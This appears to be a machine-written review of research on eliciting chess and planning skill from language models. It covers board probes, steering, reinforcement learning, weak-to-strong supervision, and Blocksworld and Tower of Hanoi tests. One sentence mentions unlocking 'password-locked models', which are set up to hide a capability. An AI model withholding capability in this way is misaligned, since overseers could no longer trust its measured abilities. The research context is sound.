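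### The board and the player inside a small model

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides evidence about why strange games might make a model play worse. Karvonen trained two small models, often called Chess-GPT, to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess, without giving them any information about the rules. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish level 0, which he estimated at about 1,300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

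Karvonen then looked for a record of the board in the model's internal activity. He trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict what is on a given square from a weighted sum of the activity. On new games, the best probes were right for 99.6% of squares. The same method reached 74.7% on a model with random weights, partly because many squares are empty and easy to guess. Most of the information about the position therefore came from what the model had learned, not from the probe.

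A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen tested whether the model's internal board affects its moves. The test subtracted the direction representing a piece the model was about to move from the model's internal activity, leaving the written game unchanged. If the model used its internal board, its new moves should be legal on a board without that piece. The share of moves that were legal on this altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

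The model's activations also contained information about the players' skill. A probe could tell games by players below 1,550 Elo from games by players above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. Estimating skill would help the model predict the next move, because weak and strong players tend to make different moves in the same position.

To use this information, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then took the difference between the averages. Calling that difference $v$, he changed the activity $x$ to

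$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive values push the model towards predicting strong players, and negative values push it towards weak ones. The larger model's scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's level 0 were:

| Start of the game | No change | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

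Random opening moves lowered the model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%, even though the positions themselves don't seem to favour the weaker player. When one level of Stockfish played a weaker one, the stronger level scored 81.2% with or without 20 random moves at the start. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as games between weak players. Shifting the model towards strong play raised its score after random openings to 43.2%, which recovers about half of the lost performance if the score from the normal position is the ceiling. This estimate may be slightly optimistic because Karvonen chose the strength and location of the shift by how well they worked.

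This supports Carlini's first explanation for the puzzles, that the model was predicting moves by weak players. Steering recovered only half of the lost performance, so his second explanation, that unusual games also make the model lose track of the board, may also be true. Chess-GPT is a tiny model trained only on chess, so gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may work differently. But GPT-3.5 behaved similarly in the comparison of formats, predicting the best move more often in games by strong players than in games by weak ones. An evaluator should therefore make the whole context look like an expert's work, because a line that asks for expert play may not be enough if the rest of the prompt looks like a beginner's.

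*Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites evidence that chess models trained to predict human games can reach a higher rating than any player in their training data. One plausible reason is that players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is often better than any one player's usual move.

### Teaching chess with examples

GPT-4o and Chess-GPT had already learned chess when experimenters tried to improve their play. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, started with small general language models that apparently had not learned it. He gave ten models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same prompt, which listed squares and pieces and asked for White's best move. None produced a legal move in 1,000 positions. The board format was unusual, so the larger models might have done better with a record of the game's moves.

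Fauber then fine-tuned two of the smallest models on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions, each paired with the move a player had made. With the largest set, the 125-million-parameter model nearly always proposed legal moves in ordinary game positions. But these test positions came from a collection of 10 million that contained only about 80,000 different combinations of board and move. Each combination appeared about 125 times on average, so a random million positions from the collection would probably include most of the test positions.

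A separate set of chess problems, in which White has to give check or checkmate in one move, is a better test of what the model had learned. In one version of the training, its results were:

| Training examples | Legal moves | Legal moves giving check or checkmate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12% |

This looks like teaching rather than elicitation, because performance rose gradually as the amount of data increased a thousandfold and was still poor at the end. By contrast, a few demonstrations were often enough to unlock the password-locked models on tasks with long answers.

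Fauber also found some skill that the model's first answers didn't show. He let the model try each problem up to 100 times, with more randomness, until a program found a legal move. More than 99% of its moves were then legal, and 24% were legal and gave check or checkmate. But the program identified the legal moves, and a player choosing legal moves at random would also sometimes give check.

With far more data, language models can learn to play well. ChessLLM, fine-tuned on complete games with the best moves, reached an estimated 1,788 Elo when it could sample up to ten times per move. Training on longer games added about 350 Elo points. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that ChessLLM produced a legal move on the first attempt 99.11% of the time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, warn that this kind of training can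 make a model's ordinary language deteriorate into fragments of chess notation. A model damaged in this way is poor evidence of what the original could do.

### Reinforcement learning without enough chess knowledge

Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to elicit better chess from three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in FEN and the legal moves, and the model reasoned before choosing a move. The training method compared several attempts at the same position.

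The experiments tested two kinds of reward. A sparse reward gave one point for the correct move and nothing for any other. A dense reward used a separate chess network to estimate the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a reasonable move earned more than a blunder. Suppose a model finds the correct move 2% of the time and makes eight attempts. All eight will be wrong 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that position under the sparse reward because every attempt scores zero. The dense reward can still give higher scores to the better moves among the eight.

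The dense reward generally worked better, and the sparse one failed completely on two of the three models. But accuracy on the puzzles levelled off at about 25–30%, compared with 60–80% for human experts. Fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning made their explanations more thorough but did not improve their final scores, and Llama's fell.

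Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models knew too little about chess for reinforcement learning to build on. They supported this with two tests. In the first, a model read a position and up to five moves and had to write the resulting position in FEN, and every model scored 0%. In the second, a model chose the better of two moves, and the instruction-tuned models scored 52.0–53.7%, barely better than guessing.

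These tests also measure whether a model can give its answer in the right format. The base models scored 12.7–42.7% when choosing between two moves, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their answers must have been unusable or biased towards the wrong option. A whole position written in FEN is also incorrect if one character is wrong. The instruction-tuned models' scores on the two-move test are better evidence of poor chess knowledge, because those models follow formats more reliably.

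Model size was probably not the obstacle. The network that supplied the dense rewards had only 270 million parameters but solved 95.4% of Lichess puzzles after training on 15 billion examples. It was trained on far more chess than the language models, which had to learn from puzzle positions and the scores of their own attempts.

Later work partly supports this explanation. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trained a model with its own version of reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The model's moves were legal 52% of the time, but its accuracy did not improve. The paper calls this a direct replication of the ceiling that Hwang and colleagues found. That description is generous, because a rate of legal moves is not comparable with puzzle accuracy, but the lack of improvement in accuracy is consistent with their finding.

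*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can work after suitable fine-tuning. Its method trains a small model on reasoning derived from a chess engine, then rewards it for finding the best move. This conflicts with the claim that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning doesn't help in chess. It doesn't conflict with the explanation that the earlier models lacked chess knowledge, because the engine-derived reasoning supplies knowledge that the 1,000 examples from o3 may not have contained.

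### How well recent models play

In late 2025, Kolasani and colleagues compared models with and without special training for reasoning. Each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that made random legal moves. A model had to use text commands to see the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the 29 others won 0.7%. OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all 30.

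Much of this difference came from how the models handled the commands. The models without reasoning training lost 71.9% of games by breaking the rules of the interaction, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models. The random opponent almost never checkmated a model. Most other games by the models without reasoning training were draws, so they also had trouble winning when they followed the instructions.

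Kolasani and colleagues recovered some of the hidden chess skill by combining models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well but often gave invalid commands. When these two models proposed moves and GPT-4.1-mini turned the proposals into a reply, every game finished properly, and the combination won much more often than the reasoning models did alone. GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled both roles, so most of the chess skill presumably came from the reasoning models.

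Their tests of different set-ups also separate chess skill from skill with the interface. The scores below are against the random opponent, with a draw counting as half a win:

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | o4-mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
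| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Both models did better when the prompt included the necessary information, so that the only remaining command was to make a move. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok's score by 27 points and o4-mini's by 8, though the smaller difference could be chance because each setting had only 30 games. Dynomight had found that such a list hurt play, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

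At low effort, o3 earned an estimated rating of 758 against a chess engine with adjustable strength, compared with an average of about 611 for Chess.com players. It scored 71.9% against the level rated 750, which alone would imply a rating above 900, but only 3.0% against the level rated 1,375. The overall estimate is below 900 because it also includes games against easier levels, where o3 must have done worse than a 900-rated player should. The matches counted timeouts and other technical failures, which may have lowered the rating.

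The ratings of o3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are not directly comparable, so the thousand-point gap between them doesn't show that o3 was that much weaker. The older model's rating comes from informal tests against different opponents and on a different scale. It also received a full game record, while o3 had to request the board and could not see earlier moves. Testing both models in both set-ups against the same engine would show how much of the difference comes from elicitation.

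Evidence about the frontier models of 2026 is much weaker. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) concludes that language models are barely at novice level. In the accompanying document, *ChessBench* (2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude summarizes benchmark results. According to this summary, Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. The summary attributes the difference to the lack of an adequate internal model of the board.

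The list clearly helped, but Claude Opus still failed 27% of the time, even though copying any item from a correct list gives a legal move. Some of those failures may have come from the format of its answers rather than from losing track of the pieces. An evaluator could check by numbering the legal moves and asking for a number. If nearly all the illegal moves disappeared, the 27% failure rate would have had little to do with chess. Running the same test with reasoning on and off would also show whether the model can work out the position when allowed to reason. Until someone does this for current models, the 2025 comparison is better evidence of what reasoning adds, even though its models are out of date.

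## One elicitation method tried on chess and on language tasks

Most chess experiments test only chess, so they can't show whether a method that works there would also work on ordinary language. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two more directly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a strong model on answers from a weaker one, and tried this elicitation method on chess puzzles, language tasks and people's preferences between chatbot replies.

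The experiment simulates a problem that developers may face later. They currently train chatbots using human raters, who will often be wrong if future models write programs too long and complex for anyone to check. Burns and colleagues hoped that flawed ratings might still be enough, because a strong model may already have the skill and only need to be shown which skill to use. Nobody can test this on superhuman models yet, so the experiment used a small model in place of the human raters.

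### How a weak model supervises a strong one

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on these labels without showing it the correct answers. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. PGR uses the supervisor's score as the baseline and this copy's score as the ceiling.

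All the models were base models related to GPT-4, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such models to score a chatbot's replies when training it with reinforcement learning.

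### Results in the three settings

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny and the student very large. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the trend in the language tasks. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

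These results don't group clearly into games and language. Reward modelling is a language task, but the better chess results were closer to those of the other language tasks than the reward modelling results were.

In the chess results, some strong students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, and PGR doesn't show this. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the student 40% before fine-tuning, and the ceiling model 80%. If training on weak labels lowers the student to 35%, its PGR is still (35 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 36%, because it beats its supervisor, even though the training has elicited nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare the student with the same model before fine-tuning whenever that model can already do the task.

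### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

A student that trains on weak labels may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. For a question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer is yes and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the student's prediction rounded to a definite 0 or 1. The student then trains towards the target

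$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight its own prediction gets. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes" and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. Ordinary training would have pushed the student towards 0.3. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start.

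On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slight harm when the student was small. Burns and colleagues report no similar gain in chess or reward modelling. Their version also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits balanced yes-or-no questions but has no direct equivalent when the answer is one of many chess moves.

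In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels new examples for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. In chess, this improved PGR, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy had levelled off under direct supervision. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

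The different effects of bootstrapping fit the earlier trends. Small steps should help in chess, where a large difference in size between supervisor and student led to a low PGR. They should help less on language tasks, where large students already recovered more of the gap than small ones.

Extra training on the text of the conversations and replies, without any information about which reply people preferred, did help reward modelling. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so this training may have given the student examples of good answers that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

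### Imitated errors and salient tasks

Burns and colleagues use mainly two factors to explain when the method works. One is how easily the student can imitate the supervisor's errors. If the errors are random, the student can't predict them and tends to learn the pattern in the correct labels. But if the supervisor always gets long questions wrong, the student can learn to do the same, which lowers its accuracy.

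They tested this with artificial labels that were all equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes, and the results varied greatly with the kind of mistake. In an extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so the student only had to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

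In the main experiments, students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. But in all three settings, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, so imitation alone doesn't explain why larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap in chess. A simpler reason may be that correct labels helped large models much more than weak labels did, so the ceiling rose while the students' accuracy stayed fairly flat.

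The other factor is salience, or how readily the strong model already represents the task. In a test on seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well on many of them with five worked examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning, so the relevant knowledge was easy to reach. The gain from extra text in reward modelling also fits this explanation, since the text may have made the qualities of a good reply more prominent in the model.

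Salience is harder to measure than imitation, and researchers risk calling a task salient only after the method has worked on it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good definition of salience. They also leave open why results were so much worse on reward modelling than on the other language tasks.

### Objections to the comparison

The chess result depends partly on the models' training data. The puzzles used the same notation as the game records in GPT-4's training data, so the student had seen many strong moves before any supervisor trained it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models play decently in positions like those probably in their training data, but generalize poorly beyond them. Weak supervision might work less well for a skill that people have never demonstrated in writing.

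The same objection applies to the language tasks, because similar questions are common online. The objection therefore weakens the comparison with superhuman models more than the comparison between chess and language. Burns and colleagues partly answered it with an image experiment in which the student had never trained on labelled pictures. AlexNet, an old image classifier, scored 56.6%, its student scored 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%.

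Puzzles also have one official answer, while people can reasonably disagree about which chatbot reply is better. Having one official answer makes scoring look more exact than it is, even in chess. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used Stockfish to check a selected group of moves that a puzzle dataset marked as wrong, and found that many were stronger than the official answer. There is no comparable tool for checking chatbot replies.

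The training procedures differed too. On the language tasks, supervisors supplied probabilities, and training stopped early if the student's fit to the weak labels on held-out questions began to worsen. In chess, supervisors supplied a single move, and students went through the data five times without early stopping. These choices could account for part of the difference in PGR. Early stopping added only about 5 points of PGR on the language tasks, but five passes may give a student more time to copy mistakes.

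The most important objection for human supervision is that small models don't make the same mistakes as humans. A model trained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong. Human errors could therefore be much easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors, and the test with copied verdicts suggests that such imitation would be very damaging. Burns and colleagues proposed testing this with schoolchildren as supervisors.

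### Which findings held up

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiment with the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the much larger Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the original result, which showed little benefit at similar model sizes. Having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels did not help consistently.

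The basic effect also appears in tasks that take several steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found it in three interactive tasks, including WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AlfWorld (household tasks described in text).

Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide the most useful later comparison because they tested the same two families of models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, on both multiple-choice questions and chess. They measured recovery from the untrained student's score. Recalculating it from the supervisor's score, as Burns and colleagues do, gives these PGRs for ordinary training on weak labels:

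| Supervisor and student | Multiple-choice questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 4B | 93% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 97% | 95% |
| OLMo2 1B and 7B | 85% | 35% |
| OLMo2 1B and 13B | 83% | 38% |

The OLMo2 models recovered much less of the performance gap in chess than on the questions, but the difference was small for most of the Qwen3 models. PGR in chess did not fall steadily as student size increased. However, the largest student had only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much larger gaps between supervisor and student in the original study.

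The high PGR figures for multiple-choice questions also overstate how much training on weak labels helped. OLMo2 13B scored 73.8% before this training and 74.7% after it, compared with 81.2% when trained on correct labels. Most of its 83% PGR came from the fact that it was already better than its supervisor.

In chess, by contrast, none of the untrained models scored above zero, largely because they did not reply with a usable move. After brief training on correct answers, the Qwen3 supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles, yet the 14B student trained on its labels reached 38.1%. More than nine in ten of those labels were wrong, so the student probably learned from them how to answer and already had most of the chess ability it showed. This is good evidence of elicitation, but the PGR of 95% is too high. It was calculated with a ceiling of 39.9%, and the same model reached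 48.2% with a better selection of weak labels and a chain of intermediate models. Using that score as the ceiling gives a PGR of 76%.

A student model doesn't always outperform its supervisor. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics using labels from a small Gemma model, Llama's score fell from 45.8% to 43.0%, just below the Gemma model's 43.5%.

Bootstrapping again helped in chess, but only slightly. With ordinary weak labels, a chain of models raised the 14B student from 38.1% to 39.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not try the chain on language tasks, so the contrast Burns and colleagues found there remains untested. None of these later experiments repeated the reward-modelling test. In 2026, Anthropic still described supervising strong models with weak ones as an open problem.

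Theoretical work gives some support to the original explanations. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used simple mathematical models to show that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher while relying on its own earlier training for parts the teacher can't capture. This is close to the idea of salience. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's advantage to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's. Their analysis also suggests that more confident predictions, which the confidence loss encourages, can help.

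More weak labels may eventually do harm. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that larger students outperformed their teachers only when training data was limited. With enough data, they matched the teacher. Burns and colleagues had expected this, since a student that fits its supervisor perfectly also reproduces its every mistake.

### What success in chess suggests about language

A method's success in chess is a reason to try it on language, but a poor guide to how much it will help. Bootstrapping helped in chess but did little for the language tasks. The confidence loss helped on yes-or-no questions, while reward modelling improved with extra training on conversations, which the other two results gave no reason to try. A method that fails in chess may still work on language, since large students with tiny supervisors recovered almost none of the gap in chess but a substantial share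 of it on language tasks.

It also matters which part of a method is supposed to transfer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved weak supervision with a filter, a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. They trained the student only on the labels with the highest estimates, and this procedure beat ordinary weak supervision in every pairing of models they tested, in chess, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

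The trained filter itself did not carry over from chess to language tasks. Given one correct and one incorrect label for a multiple-choice question, a filter trained on chess rated the correct one higher only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter trained on other multiple-choice questions did so 92% of the time. Anyone who develops such a method on chess will probably need correct answers from the new task to retrain the filter.

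Multiple-choice questions are also the kind of language task most like a chess puzzle, since both have an answer key. For advice or conversation, the poor results in reward modelling are more relevant than the results on chess or multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model seems to generalize well from weak labels, someone has to check this against judgements more reliable than the supervisor's. In chess, an engine can easily provide those judgements. For conversation, evaluators would need a set of carefully judged replies to tell whether the method had worked.

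## Planning puzzles and planning in ordinary language

Planning puzzles are easier to vary than chess, which is a single long-studied game usually written in one or two familiar notations. Researchers can state the same puzzle in formal notation, in English, or with every name scrambled, and a program can still check the answer. They can therefore see how much a model's skill depends on wording and how far it extends to requests such as arranging a trip.

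### A problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, the most familiar example, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions:

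| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, C has nothing on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A has nothing on it |
| Put C on the table | The hand holds C | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up B | B is on the table with nothing on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C has nothing on it | B is on C, the hand is empty |
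| Pick up A | A is on the table with nothing on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B has nothing on it | A is on B, the hand is empty |

If the hand puts A on B as soon as A is free, it achieves half the goal but has to take A off again before it can move B onto C.

A program can check a plan without being able to solve the puzzle. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "C is on A". For each action, it checks that the action's preconditions are in the list and rejects the plan if one is missing. Otherwise it updates the list with the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the list contains the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and check the plans with a standard program called VAL.

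### Changing the names

*PlanBench* (2022) turned problems like this into a test for language models, and even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld problems. A model might pass some of them without planning, because Blocksworld is a textbook example and the model's training data probably contained many solutions.

We can check for this with obfuscation, which means renaming a puzzle's objects and actions while leaving its logical structure unchanged. In Mystery Blocksworld, the new names are either ordinary words with misleading meanings or random strings. If a model plans by the rules, the new names should not matter, because the six-step plan above works whatever we call the blocks and actions.

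In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names and one of 600 with random names. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, solved seven with misleading names and five with random names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on problems with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8% with the usual names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random names.

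o1-preview's performance depended heavily on the names. But it still solved more than a third of the problems with meaningless names, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words. Renaming also makes a problem harder to read and keep track of, so a low score with new names doesn't prove that a model can't plan.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and gave each model one attempt without tools. They compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search for a valid sequence of actions. Each planner had 30 minutes per task. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, were:

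| Solver | Usual names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 planning competition, depends on the mix of domains. The model solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches while the planner solved 23, but it solved only 16 about coordinating planetary rovers while the planner solved 31. The planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas the models need far more computing power.

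In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a renamed domain from its structure. It consistently identified four of the eight, including Blocksworld, so memory could have helped there. But after the renaming it solved seven fewer tasks in total across those four domains and seven fewer across the four it never identified, so its ability to plan without meaningful names doesn't seem to depend on recognising the puzzle. Differences of a few tasks could be chance, since Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks after the renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might recover some of the loss.

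Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, went further and turned Blocksworld into an abstract puzzle about graphs, which removes the idea of stacking as well as the names. They also checked whether plans were as short as possible. In their main problems, the blocks needed for the goal tower all start in different stacks, and the bottom one is already on the table. If $T$ is the set of these blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

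$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

actions. Each block in the way takes two actions to remove, and each goal block except the bottom one takes two to move. With three goal blocks that have 4, 2 and 1 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 2 = 18 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with over 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners began to struggle at about 25. In the graph version, it began to fail at around 90 and failed consistently above 150. The formula makes its advantage over the planners less surprising, because a solver that clears each stack separately hardly needs to search. When two goal blocks shared a stack, this shortcut worked less well, and the model's valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues write that the model's plans were optimal whenever it succeeded, but this is hard to reconcile with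 their totals for the simpler problems, where it solved about 58% and found a shortest plan for only 21%.

### Following the rules of unfamiliar games

To plan in a new game, a model must work out which moves are legal and what each one does. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested these skills separately with General Game Playing, a framework that gives players a game's rules as logical statements. The study used 35 games, including chess, checkers and a version of Snake, and a simulator supplied the correct answers.

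They scored answers by their overlap with the correct set of facts and by whether they matched it exactly. The overlap is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. If the correct state has four facts and the model gives three of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is 3/5. The percentages of exact answers were:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
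|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one given move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| All legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| State after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five legal moves and the resulting state | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |
| State after five moves, numbered names | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| State after five moves, dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
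| State after five moves, random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Applying a given move was easier than finding every legal one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state exactly 85% of the time but gave a complete list of legal moves only 15% of the time. Exact scoring is harsh on long lists because one missing move counts as a failure, and the average overlap for these lists was 0.78.

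Accuracy fell over longer sequences, as one would expect if errors accumulate. If Gemini 2.5 Pro made independent errors at its one-move rate, it would get 0.956⁵, or about 80%, of the five-move states right, but it got 73.4%. Renaming also lowered accuracy more over longer sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped by about 9 points after one move and 18 after ten.

Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of obfuscation mild, which fits the overlap scores for the two Gemini models, but GPT-OSS fell from 38.9% exact answers to 8.3% or less. Dictionary words lowered exact scores the most in all four models, perhaps because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules. By contrast, o1-preview had done worse on Blocksworld with random names than with misleading words, so evaluators should try more than one kind of obfuscation.

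Some errors had little to do with logic. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30% of the five-move states right, while the weaker Flash model got them all right. The Pro model had repeatedly produced the right facts with invalid syntax, which scored zero. Under METR's guidelines, this would count as a spurious failure. In a farming game, the written rules accidentally made players lose some of their goods when they bought something else. The models made the common-sense assumption that players kept these goods, so the simulator marked their answers wrong.

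### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about planning puzzles began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. The number of moves is therefore $M(n) = 2M(n-1)+1$, which gives $2^n-1$. Eight disks need 255 moves and fifteen need 32,767.

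Accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight disks, and the models wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had tokens to spare. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models might face fundamental barriers.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes roughly 328,000 tokens, but the models' limit was 64,000, enough for puzzles with up to 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger puzzles.

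A long list of moves also leaves almost no room for error, so a model could understand the puzzle well and still score zero. If errors are independent, a model needs to get 99.73% of moves right to solve the eight-disk puzzle half the time, and 99.998% to do the same with 15 disks.

The output limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, because the whole solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites an output with a line to that effect. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk solution typically came at around move 40 or 50, whereas an answer that was only cut short would contain no wrong moves.

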